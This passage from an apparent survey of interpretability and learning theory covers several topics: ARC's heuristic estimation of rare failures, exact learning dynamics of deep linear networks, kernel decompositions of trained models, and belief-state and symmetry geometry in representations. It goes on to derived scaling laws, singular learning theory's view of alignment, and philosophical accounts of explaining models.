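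Knowing the structure is most useful for estimating the probability of rare events. ARC gives the example of a failure that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding the failure rate by sampling would take around $10^{18}$ runs. If the structure shows that the conditions are independent, about three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities, which can then be multiplied to get the failure rate.

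In 2025, ARC found calculations that compete with sampling for several random mathematical problems, such as estimating the chance that a random point satisfies many random linear inequalities. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) then did the same for whole networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied simple networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The networks had random weights and Gaussian inputs.

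Their method extends the calculation above. It describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants, which are the means, the variances and covariances, and higher-order numbers that would all be 0 if the activations were exactly Gaussian. It uses the weights to calculate each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, without running the network on any inputs. If the calculation tracks cumulants up to order $K$ in a network with $n$ units per layer, its mean squared error shrinks like $1/n^K$.

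Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the method reaches a small mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, while sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU units. For networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to order 4 did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the calculations often take longer in practice, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

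The advantage grows for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a network's output exceeds a threshold, using as much computation as running the network on 5,695 samples. When the true probability is about one in 570,000, that many samples will almost certainly contain no such case. The calculation from the weights was typically within 30 percent of the true probability.

ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd then opened a contest to improve on these methods, in which entrants could use calculation, sampling or both. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. But AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that variations of sampling tended to do best in the first phase, on networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. The organisers made the second-phase networks wider and shallower to give calculation a better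 chance. One entry in that phase, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), took 75 percent of its estimate from calculation and 25 percent from sampling, and did better than with either alone. A blend may be sensible for someone who only wants a good estimate, but its success fits poorly with the idea that anyone who understands a network can do without sampling.

### Trained networks

All these results concern untrained networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* defends this choice by comparing random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The next step would be to update the calculation as training changes the weights. This is harder because training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that tracks only the low-order ones will miss them. ARC proposes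 building up "advice" during training about which cumulants to track.

ARC has a separate test, called surprise accounting, for whether an explanation of a trained network is complete. The test adds the number of facts that had to be checked for the explanation and the surprise that remains in the network's behaviour given the explanation, both measured in bits. ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight yes-or-no inputs that always outputs "true." Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have produced either output, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. Since an OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, about 106 bits of surprise remain, for a total of 107. A better explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the last gate always receives one "true." Checking this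 takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, applies both tests to small networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest has 10 parameters and handles two numbers. ARC derived an error rate of about one in 13,000 from its weights with a handful of operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The total surprise was about 40 bits, plausibly as much as training put in, so ARC considers this network fully understood. For a network with 32 parameters, ARC's calculation roughly matched sampling.

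The third network has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden units compute. Several of these units track the largest number so far, leaving out one position, and ARC used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time. Many researchers would call ARC's account a partial explanation of the trained network. ARC calls it incomplete because ARC has not produced an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy, and says that even matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

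### A bound that holds or a guess that improves

If a compact proof is correct, no later discovery about the network can overturn it. The main objection, which ARC makes, is that the proof has to cover every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with its success, so the bound gets looser as the proof gets shorter. Defenders can reply that a loose bound is still true, and that in the networks trained to find the largest number, bounds tightened when the explanation was more faithful. That is a fair answer when someone can find the missing structure, but it doesn't help with errors that have no structure. Gross and colleagues themselves suggest that heuristic estimates may be the way to deal with those errors.

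A heuristic estimate can be wrong without any sign of the error. In the two-layer example, someone who overlooked the shared input would have reported 0.329, nearly twice the true value. A person can also deliberately bias an estimate by pointing out only the correlations that push it the way they want. The main open problem Christiano and colleagues pose is whether any estimator can accept the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

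One reply is to impose conditions on the estimator. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that it should not be able to predict its own errors. If we expect the next argument to raise an estimate, we should raise it now. The other reply is to measure the errors, as Wu and colleagues did by comparing their estimates with averages over some 17 billion samples. This is good evidence about typical random networks, but not about networks that an adversary has chosen to defeat the method, which Wu and colleagues list among the unsolved problems.

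Even a successful calculation might not amount to understanding. ARC expects that explanations of real networks may be as large as the networks and just as incomprehensible to people, so that an algorithm would have to read them. Such an explanation would not help a loan applicant who wants a reason, but a developer could still use it to work out how often a network will fail in a way that no test has caught.

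In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director separates two bets behind this programme. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, as the phenomena studied by mathematicians and physicists have nearly always turned out to have. The director thinks this is very likely. The second is that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. The director thinks this has a less than 50 percent chance of being true, and gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

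## Explaining a model from its data and its training algorithm

Someone who has derived a network's error rate from its weights may still not know why training produced those weights. Researchers who seek a structural explanation look for the reason in the data and the training algorithm. If they succeed, they should be able to predict before training what a network will learn and how different data would change it.

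For most networks, nobody can fully derive the trained model from its data and training algorithm. The clearest exception is a simple network that only multiplies its input by matrices.

### A network that learns about animals and plants

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that learns which properties belong to which items. It has two layers of weights and no nonlinear units:

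$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x.$$

Such a deep linear network can't compute anything that a single matrix couldn't. But it learns very differently from a single matrix, and we can solve the equations for its learning exactly. Here is a version of their example, where 1 means that the item has the property:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
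| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each item has its own input unit, so this table is also the input-output correlation matrix $\Sigma$, up to a constant that only changes the unit of time. If training reduces the squared error in very small steps, the weights follow

$$\tau \frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^{\top}(\Sigma - W_2W_1), \qquad \tau \frac{dW_2}{dt} = (\Sigma - W_2W_1)W_1^{\top},$$

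where $\tau$ sets the speed. The data appear in these equations only through $\Sigma$.

The singular value decomposition splits $\Sigma$ into a sum of modes:

$$\Sigma = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^{\top}.$$

Each mode pairs a pattern over the items, $v_\alpha$, with a pattern over the properties, $u_\alpha$, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ measures how strong the pairing is. The table has four modes. The strongest, with a singular value of $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, gives all the items the same weight. The next, with $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, separates animals from plants. The last two, with a singular value of 1 each, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

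Suppose the weights start out small and random. The network's overall matrix $W_2W_1$ then has the same modes as $\Sigma$, but with strengths $a_\alpha$ that start near zero. In each mode, both layers contribute the same factor $b$, so $a = b^2$. The equations above reduce to $\tau\, db/dt = b(s - a)$, and therefore

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0},$$

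where $a_0$ is the initial strength. A mode grows slowly while $a$ is tiny, then quickly, and levels off at $s$. To get from a small value $\varepsilon$ to within $\varepsilon$ of $s$, it needs a time of about

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon},$$

so the network learns strong modes first. With $a_0 = 0.001$, learning goes like this:

| Time (in units of $\tau$) | Mode for all items | Animals or plants | Canary or salmon | "A canary flies" | "A salmon flies" |
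|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% | 1% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 94% | 37% | 5% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 100% | 95% | 29% | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The last column shows a mistake that nothing in the data directly suggests: partway through training, the network's prediction that a salmon flies rises above 0. At the end of training, the first two modes each contribute 1/4 to this prediction and the canary-salmon mode contributes −1/2, which gives the correct answer of 0. But the −1/2 comes late, after the network has learned that a salmon is an animal and that some animals fly, but before it has learned how a salmon differs from a canary. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children who go through a stage of believing that worms have bones.

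A network with only one weight matrix, starting from zero, has learned the same fraction, $1 - e^{-t/\tau}$, of every mode at time $t$. The three contributions therefore cancel throughout training, and the network never predicts that a salmon flies. So the mistake depends on both the hierarchy in the data and the depth of the network.

The derivation also covers data sets that nobody has tried. If each item had $k$ unique properties instead of one, the animal-plant mode would have a singular value of $\sqrt{k+2}$ and the canary-salmon mode $\sqrt{k}$, so the network would still learn the broad distinction first for any $k$. Saxe and colleagues prove something similar for data in which properties pass down an evolutionary tree with occasional mutations. They also work out when a network can't learn a category at all. At one noise level, with 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a network can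 learn a group of 40 items that share 40 properties but not a group of 30 items that share 30.

The solution determines how similar the internal representations of any two items are, but not what any single hidden unit does, because we can rotate all the representations together without changing the output.

All of this requires small initial weights, nearly uncorrelated inputs and a linear network. Earlier simulations of a nonlinear network showed the same progression from broad to fine distinctions, but the resemblance is only qualitative.

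### Predictions as sums over training examples

There is also an exact result for nonlinear networks, which Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived from little more than the chain rule. Suppose a model with weights $\Theta$ gives the output $f(x,\Theta)$, and training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The weights then move along the negative gradient of the average loss on $N$ training examples. By the chain rule, the output for any input $x$ changes at the rate

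$$\frac{d}{dt}f(x,\Theta_t) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} K_t(x,x_n)\,\ell'_n(t), \qquad K_t(x,x') = \nabla_\Theta f(x,\Theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\Theta f(x',\Theta_t).$$

Here $\ell'_n(t)$ is the slope of the loss on example $n$ with respect to the model's output for it. The kernel $K_t$ measures how similarly the two outputs respond to changes in the weights. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives

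$$f(x,\Theta_T) = f(x,\Theta_0) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n(x), \qquad c_n(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\int_0^T \ell'_n(t)\,K_t(x,x_n)\,dt.$$

The final prediction is the initial output plus one contribution, $c_n(x)$, from each training example.

A linear loan model has two yes-or-no features, a steady job and an existing debt, and its weights start at zero. It trains on two past borrowers. Ann had a job and no debt and repaid (label 1), while Bob had a job and a debt and defaulted (label 0). Training ends with a weight of +1 on the job and −1 on the debt. For this linear model, the kernel between two people is the number of features they both have. A new applicant with a job and no debt scores 1, with Ann contributing +2 and Bob −1. An applicant with a debt and no job scores −1, all of it from Bob.

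Domingos argues that this makes deep networks much easier to interpret, because their weights are in effect a superposition of the training examples. He also argues that it casts doubt on the idea that networks discover new representations of their data. The identity is correct, but it explains less than he claims. It holds for any differentiable model and any data, including data with random labels, so by itself it doesn't explain why one network generalises and another doesn't. To compute the kernel, we have to follow the gradients through all of training, which means running the process we wanted to explain. The coefficients also depend on the input whose prediction we are decomposing, as Domingos acknowledges, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine each training example has a fixed coefficient.

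The explanation still depends on the learned representation, because the representation affects the kernel. Within one mode of the deep linear network, the kernel is $2a$, so it grows as the network learns, while for the single matrix it is always 1. That difference produced the flying salmon. Guo, He and Morel (2026) point out in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* that the kernel stays fixed only in the limit of infinitely wide networks, under particular initial conditions, and that the best real networks do substantially better than their fixed-kernel counterparts.

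Later work removes the assumption of infinitely small steps. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact version of the identity for ordinary training steps, with a separate kernel machine for each step. Guo and colleagues extend the identity to training on random batches, including training with Adam, a widely used algorithm. Their version describes the expected output, up to an error proportional to the step size, and requires activation functions smoother than ReLU.

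The kernel identity accounts exactly for a finished training run, but predicting the outcome before training also requires knowing or assuming something about the data.

### Beliefs in the shape of a fractal

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest assumption about the data, that a known hidden Markov process generates them. At each step, such a process emits a token (for a language model, a word or part of a word) and moves to another hidden state, with fixed probabilities. One example repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Someone who starts reading in the middle sees only the digits and has to work out the position in the pattern.

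The best possible reader keeps a probability for each hidden state. If $\eta$ is the row of these probabilities and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting $x$ and moving from one state to another, then on seeing $x$ the reader updates to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. After reading "10" with no earlier context, the reader is evenly split between expecting the fixed 0 and expecting the fixed 1. After "01", the next digit must be the random one. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is 1 with a probability of 75 percent in the first case and certainly 0 in the second, so the reader needs to keep the two cases apart.

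Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only on next-token prediction would also encode these beliefs in its activations, in a form that a linear map could recover. When a process has three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and for one process they studied, the possible beliefs form a fractal. They trained a transformer on that process and used linear regression to map its 64 final-layer activations to the predicted beliefs. When plotted, the mapped activations closely resembled the fractal.

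Fitting a map to a target shape might produce that shape even if the model does not represent it, so the experiment included controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared in the 80 percent of cases left out of the regression. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs made the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

Still, for this process the beliefs and the next-token probabilities have much the same geometry, so the result can't show that the network represents anything beyond the next token. Shai and colleagues therefore also tested a process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. It leads to 36 distinct beliefs, many with the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between beliefs with an $R^2$ (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.95,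 against 0.31 for the distances between next-token probabilities. They found these beliefs only by combining the activations of all layers, which fits the theory, since the final layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token.

A linear map that recovers the beliefs doesn't prove that the network uses them, for the same reason that a probe's accuracy doesn't. But researchers can rarely derive such a detailed shape from the data before they run a probe.

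### Why the months form a circle

Language models represent the months of the year as points arranged roughly in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from a symmetry in ordinary text. How often two months occur near each other depends only on how far apart they are in the year.

They prove this for word embedding models, which give each word a vector based only on which words occur near which. Earlier work had shown that these vectors come from the strongest eigenvectors of a matrix with entries of approximately

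$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

The four seasons are enough to show how the symmetry produces a circle. Let the entry be 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones:

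$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 & -0.4 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 1 & 0.2 & -0.4\\ -0.4 & 0.2 & 1 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & -0.4 & 0.2 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its largest eigenvalue, 1.4, has two eigenvectors, proportional to (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). These place winter at (0.84, 0), spring at (0, 0.84), summer at (−0.84, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.84), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. Another eigenvector is constant and only shifts all the points together. The last has an eigenvalue of 0.2 and moves the seasons alternately up and down by 0.22, which gives the circle a slight ripple.

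Other numbers would change the size of the circle and the ripple, but any matrix with this symmetry has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors. If association falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, which makes the circle the most prominent shape. Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them.

Karkada and colleagues found that these predictions closely match both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. The predicted curves have one adjustable number, the rate at which association falls with distance. For places, the theory correctly predicts that the main directions vary slowly across the map of the United States.

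They also removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still arranged the months in a circle in the correct order. They left out "May," which is also a verb. They explain the result by the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski," for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August," so it carries information about where those months belong. The more seasonal words a vocabulary has, the larger the corresponding eigenvalues, while the number of deleted entries stays the same. As this explanation implies, a handful of strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

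*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) proves a similar result for any finite group of symmetries, and for some infinite ones. It applies the theorem to major and minor chords, where the symmetries are transposition and inversion, and derives music theory's circle of fifths.

The proofs cover word embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it appears. The theory doesn't describe how language models adjust a word's representation to its context. In an example from Karkada and colleagues, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

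### How fast a language model improves with more text

Developers have long known that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls roughly as a power of the amount of training text. They found the exponent by training models and fitting a curve. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead derives it from two properties of the text.

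The first is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text. With $n$ tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its eventual minimum by an amount proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$. The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. At a distance of $n$ tokens, the correlation is assumed to be proportional to $n^{-\beta}$.

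A sample of $P$ tokens gives estimates of these correlations with random errors of about $P^{-1/2}$. A correlation at distance $n$ stands out from the noise only if $n^{-\beta}$ is larger than that, so the model can learn to use context up to a distance of about

$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

Suppose the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance. Then the excess loss comes mainly from the context it can't yet use:

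$$\text{excess loss} \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text should extend the usable context by a factor of 3.7 and reduce the excess loss by 35 percent. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141, and the predicted reduction for the same increase in text is 28 percent.

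They then trained transformers on increasing amounts of each text. The 95 percent intervals for the measured exponents overlapped the predicted ranges in up to 10 of 12 fits for TinyStories and in all 8 for WikiText. As the theory also predicts, the learning curves for different context lengths fell on one curve after rescaling.

Cagnetta and colleagues had no free parameter to adjust to improve this match, but their prediction isn't entirely independent of neural networks. They estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models, because counting long sequences of words directly would require far too much text. Several different architectures gave nearly the same value, which supports the estimate. Earlier language models wrote the text in TinyStories, so WikiText is the only test on human writing. The tests cover only a few tens of tokens of usable context, whereas current models work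 with contexts of more than 100,000 tokens.

Another derivation starts from word frequencies. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) connects the steady growth of vocabulary in longer texts to the way uncertainty falls with context, and then to scaling laws. It states the assumptions behind each step but doesn't explain why language has these statistics.

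### A rule inferred from experiments

A precise rule about a network's behaviour need not be a derivation from its data and training. Panelli, Almhaithawi and colleagues (2025), in *Prime Convolutional Model*, trained small convolutional networks to find the remainder when a whole number is divided by $m$. The input describes a run of $B$ consecutive numbers by their prime factors. When $m$ is a prime $p$, they found that the network succeeds exactly when

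$$p \le B + 2.$$

For larger primes $p$, the model recognises the remainder 0 and the $B$ highest remainders, and guesses at random among the rest. If so, its accuracy should be about $(B+2)/p$. With $B = 8$, this gives 0.91 for $p = 11$, 0.77 for 13 and 0.59 for 17. The measured accuracies were 0.92, 0.76 and 0.59.

The rule predicts errors as well as successes, which most feature scores can't do. It had one exception among the primes up to 30. The rule predicted that the network would handle 23 with $B = 24$ and a small filter, but the network was right only 92 percent of the time.

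Panelli and colleagues call their approach theoretical explainability, but they inferred the rule from the results rather than deriving it from gradient descent. Their main theorem assumes one of these empirical rules and derives consequences for powers of primes. A plausible reason for the rule is that the position of a multiple of $p$ within the run determines the remainder. That would account for only $B$ of the remainders, though, and the network recognises $B + 1$. Until someone accounts for the extra one, the rule is a very good description of the network's behaviour, but the behaviour remains unexplained.

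### From data to behaviour on new inputs

*You Are What You Eat* (2025), by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, applies the structural position to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Developers pursue alignment mostly by choosing training data, including examples of good behaviour and human ratings of answers. These data shape the structures that form inside the model, and those structures determine how it behaves in situations the data didn't cover. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, so they may give different answers on new inputs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that testing can't give enough assurance, and developers need to understand each link from data to structure to behaviour.

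For the first link they rely on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, where many different weight settings can give the same function. The theory compares regions of weight space. Given $n$ training examples, Bayesian inference assigns each region a probability, and the region with the lower free energy is the more probable. Around a solution $u$, the free energy is approximately

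$$n\,\ell_n(u) + \lambda(u)\log n,$$

where $\ell_n(u)$ is the average loss on the training examples and $\lambda(u)$ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity.

The volume of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ decreases. For example, if a model has one weight $w$ and its loss exceeds the minimum by $w^2$, the weights whose loss is within 0.0001 of the minimum fill an interval 0.02 wide, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the excess is $w^4$, the interval is 0.2 wide and $\lambda$ is 1/4. A solution with a lower $\lambda$ therefore has more weight settings around it with nearly the same loss, and needs less precision to specify.

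Now suppose a model could learn either the intended rule or a simpler shortcut. The shortcut has an average loss 0.01 higher, but its $\lambda$ is lower by 10. It has the lower free energy as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{10}{0.01} = 1000,$$

which holds up to about 9,100 examples. So even if the intended rule fits the data best, inference can favour the shortcut until there are enough examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that training could settle on such a simplification of what its developers wanted.

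The mathematics concerns Bayesian inference, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which may find other solutions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment with small transformers in which gradient descent did behave similarly to Bayesian inference. The networks first approached a simple solution that generalised, then moved to a more complex one that had a lower loss but memorised the training tasks. A preference for low $\lambda$ is therefore not bad in itself. It helps if the simpler solution is the intended one, which can't be determined from the formula.

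They also respond to two other views. The first is that developers have come this far by trial and error and can continue that way. They reply that trial and error also produced the first steam engines, but accidents followed as engineers raised pressures and temperatures, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The analogy supports having some theory, but not specifically this one. The second view is that nobody will ever understand neural networks well enough, so it would be better to work on safeguards and policy. In response, they cite the interpretable features that researchers have found in large language models, and the physics of stars, which once seemed just as inaccessible. They admit that the understanding needed for safety may still be unattainable, so their argument supports doing the research more than it supports relying on it.

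### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They compare deep linear networks to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and use to understand harder cases. Other evidence comes from limits such as infinite width, from simple empirical laws, and from similar representations that appear in very different networks. Theory has also had some practical success. For instance, it has helped developers choose training settings on a small network that still work on a much larger one.

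Simon and colleagues want the theory, which they call learning mechanics, to start from first principles, make quantitative predictions that experiments can test, and have clearly stated limits. It would describe averages and other coarse quantities, and it would give accurate typical values rather than guaranteed bounds. They chose this level of detail deliberately, comparing a theory of every detail to a map as large as the world. Learning mechanics would therefore do little to explain a rejected loan applicant's own case. They leave the details of individual networks to mechanistic interpretability, which they hope will be the biology of deep learning while learning mechanics becomes its physics.

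There is a fairly strong case that such a theory is possible, since several of its parts already make successful predictions. But the parts aren't yet connected. The equations for the deep linear network don't give a scaling exponent for English text, and the derivation of that exponent doesn't involve internal representations. Karkada and colleagues come closest to connecting a statistic of real text with the internal representations of a large model, but only for a few families of words.

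### Data that nobody designed

The obvious objection is that real data don't come with a description of the process that generated them. Shai and colleagues could calculate the correct beliefs because they had written that process for their tokens, but nobody has written one for English. They note that a hidden Markov model with enough states can generate data of any complexity, but this doesn't help much, because nobody could list the states or calculate the beliefs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that nobody thinks an image classifier learns the exact distribution its pictures came from.

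One reply is that a theory may need only a few measurable statistics. Saxe and colleagues used a correlation matrix, Karkada and colleagues used word co-occurrences, and Cagnetta and colleagues used two exponents. None of them had to know how the data arose. But each theory can explain only what follows from its statistics. Co-occurrences can explain why the months form a circle, but not how a model works out which month a story is set in. Different processes can also produce the same correlations, so this kind of explanation identifies what the network picked up from the data but not the process that produced the data.

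Singular learning theory gives a more general answer. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, treats the true distribution as unknown and seeks results that hold for any such distribution under some technical conditions. But the value of $\lambda$ depends on that distribution. Researchers can estimate $\lambda$ from data for a given network. The estimate measures how complex a solution is, but it doesn't identify which regularities in the data made it that complex.

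A third approach is to put a known process into realistic text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) pushed a language model's activations in one of eight unrelated directions at a time while it wrote 400,000 short documents. The direction followed a Markov chain arranged as a ring, usually staying the same from one token to the next and otherwise moving to one of the two neighbouring directions. The text looked ordinary, but Jerpelea knew the hidden state behind every token and could calculate what an ideal reader would believe about it.

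A small transformer trained on this text tracked the hidden state. A linear map from its activations recovered the ideal reader's beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49 and identified the correct state 58 percent of the time. The ideal reader, who knew exactly how the text was generated, did so 76 percent of the time. Much of the transformer's performance came from recognising each direction's effect on the text. A second transformer, trained on text where the state jumped at random among the eight directions, still reached an $R^2$ of 0.41.

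The arrangement of the eight states separates the two networks more clearly. In the first network, the average activations for the states appeared to form a ring, but Jerpelea noticed that this could be an artefact. Just after a change of state, the activations may still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and this alone would make the averages for neighbouring states more similar. So Jerpelea used only the text before the first change in each document. The ring was still present, though no longer the most prominent shape. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders of eight states, the true one fitted best, while in the control networks it ranked near the middle.

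Jerpelea shows that a network can pick up the structure of a hidden variable from text that contains much else. But a researcher designed the variable, giving it eight states and a simple rule for moving between them. Experiments with planted variables can't show whether the hidden variables of ordinary language are anything like this one.

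## Is a trained model a mathematical object or an empirical one?

Jerpelea planted a pattern in text and then looked for it in a network's activations. Gross and colleagues proved theorems about their networks. Which approach is better depends partly on what kind of thing a trained model is. If it is a mathematical object, every fact about it is a mathematical fact, and experiments on a sample of inputs can only suggest what a proof would establish. If it is more like an organism, experiments are the normal way to explain it.

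### The case for mathematics

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that we should interpret explanations of models as mathematical explanations. The argument rests on three premises:

1. A trained model is a mathematical object. Textbooks present machine learning as a procedure that fits a function to a set of examples, and theorems show that neural networks can approximate very large classes of functions.
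2. A model is also software, and software is abstract. The same program can run on many computers, and it sets a standard for all of them. If a chip malfunctions, the computer has made a mistake, but the program is unchanged.
3. Philosophers developed causal accounts of explanation for concrete things, such as colliding particles. Functions don't collide or transfer energy.

Buijsman doesn't deny that something physical happens when a bank's computer refuses an application. But the applicant's question isn't about currents in a chip, and its answer would be the same on any other working computer. This argument is convincing as long as the computer works. If a memory fault changes one of the weights, the computer may refuse someone whom the model approves, and then only the physical process explains the refusal.

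On Buijsman's account, a good explanation of a model shows how one thing depends on another, such as how the output would differ for another input, or what function training would have produced from other data. It doesn't have to be a proof. Buijsman adapts this from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, but doesn't require the dependence to be causal. In pure mathematics, this approach raises odd questions about what would follow if something impossible were true, such as 2 + 2 being 5, and some philosophers appeal to impossible worlds to answer them. With a model, we can usually find out what would change by running it on another input or training it again on other data.

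One of Buijsman's examples is facial recognition systems that were far less accurate for people with dark skin than for people with light skin. The gap was so large, rather than much smaller, because the training data consisted mainly of light-skinned faces. When developers made the data more representative, the gap shrank significantly.

Experiments on a network's internal parts also remain legitimate. Woodward lists four conditions for an intervention, and Buijsman finds that changes to a model meet all of them if they are stated in terms of dependence instead of causation. When a researcher sets an activation, the activation no longer depends on earlier layers and can affect the output only through later ones. The results of causal abstraction would still hold, although the method might need a new name.

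Dropping causes makes it difficult to say why an application explains its refusal and not the other way round, because equations, unlike causes, have no direction. If a mother divides 23 strawberries among three children, each gets 7 and 2 are left over, but we can also work out from those numbers that she had 23. Some philosophers reply that questions running backward, from decision to application, have no definite answer, since many different applications would have led to approval. But programs that compute counterfactual explanations pick out the one nearest to the actual application, so Buijsman relies instead on the order of steps in a program. A computer has to read the application before reaching a decision, and changing the decision by hand doesn't change the application.

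That seems right, but it means a model has to be more than a function in the mathematical sense, which only pairs inputs with outputs and has no steps. The direction comes from the procedure that computes the function, and Buijsman also appeals to the causal links in the computers that run it.

### A theorem that explains a whole class of models

Buijsman's best example doesn't depend on any procedure. It concerns lending models and other classifiers that are fair by one standard and unfair by another. Suppose a share $b$ of some group would repay a loan, and a model approves a share $t$ of those who would repay and a share $f$ of those who wouldn't. Its approval rate for the group is

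$$a = bt + (1-b)f.$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for two groups, their approval rates differ by

$$a_1 - a_2 = (b_1 - b_2)(t - f).$$

The rates can be equal only if both groups repay equally often, or if $t = f$, which means that the model can't tell good borrowers from bad ones. With repayment rates of 60 and 40 percent, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, the model approves 62 percent of one group and 48 percent of the other. (The theorem that Buijsman cites, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, asks for unbiased risk estimates in each group instead of equal approval rates.)

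Finding this gap in a thousand models would not tell an auditor that the next one must have it too. The derivation shows why no choice of data or architecture could remove the gap while $t$ and $f$ stay equal across the groups. Buijsman calls this an explanation by constraint. It has no temporal order, so Buijsman accepts that explanations of models get their direction from more than one source.

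### Four accounts written for nature

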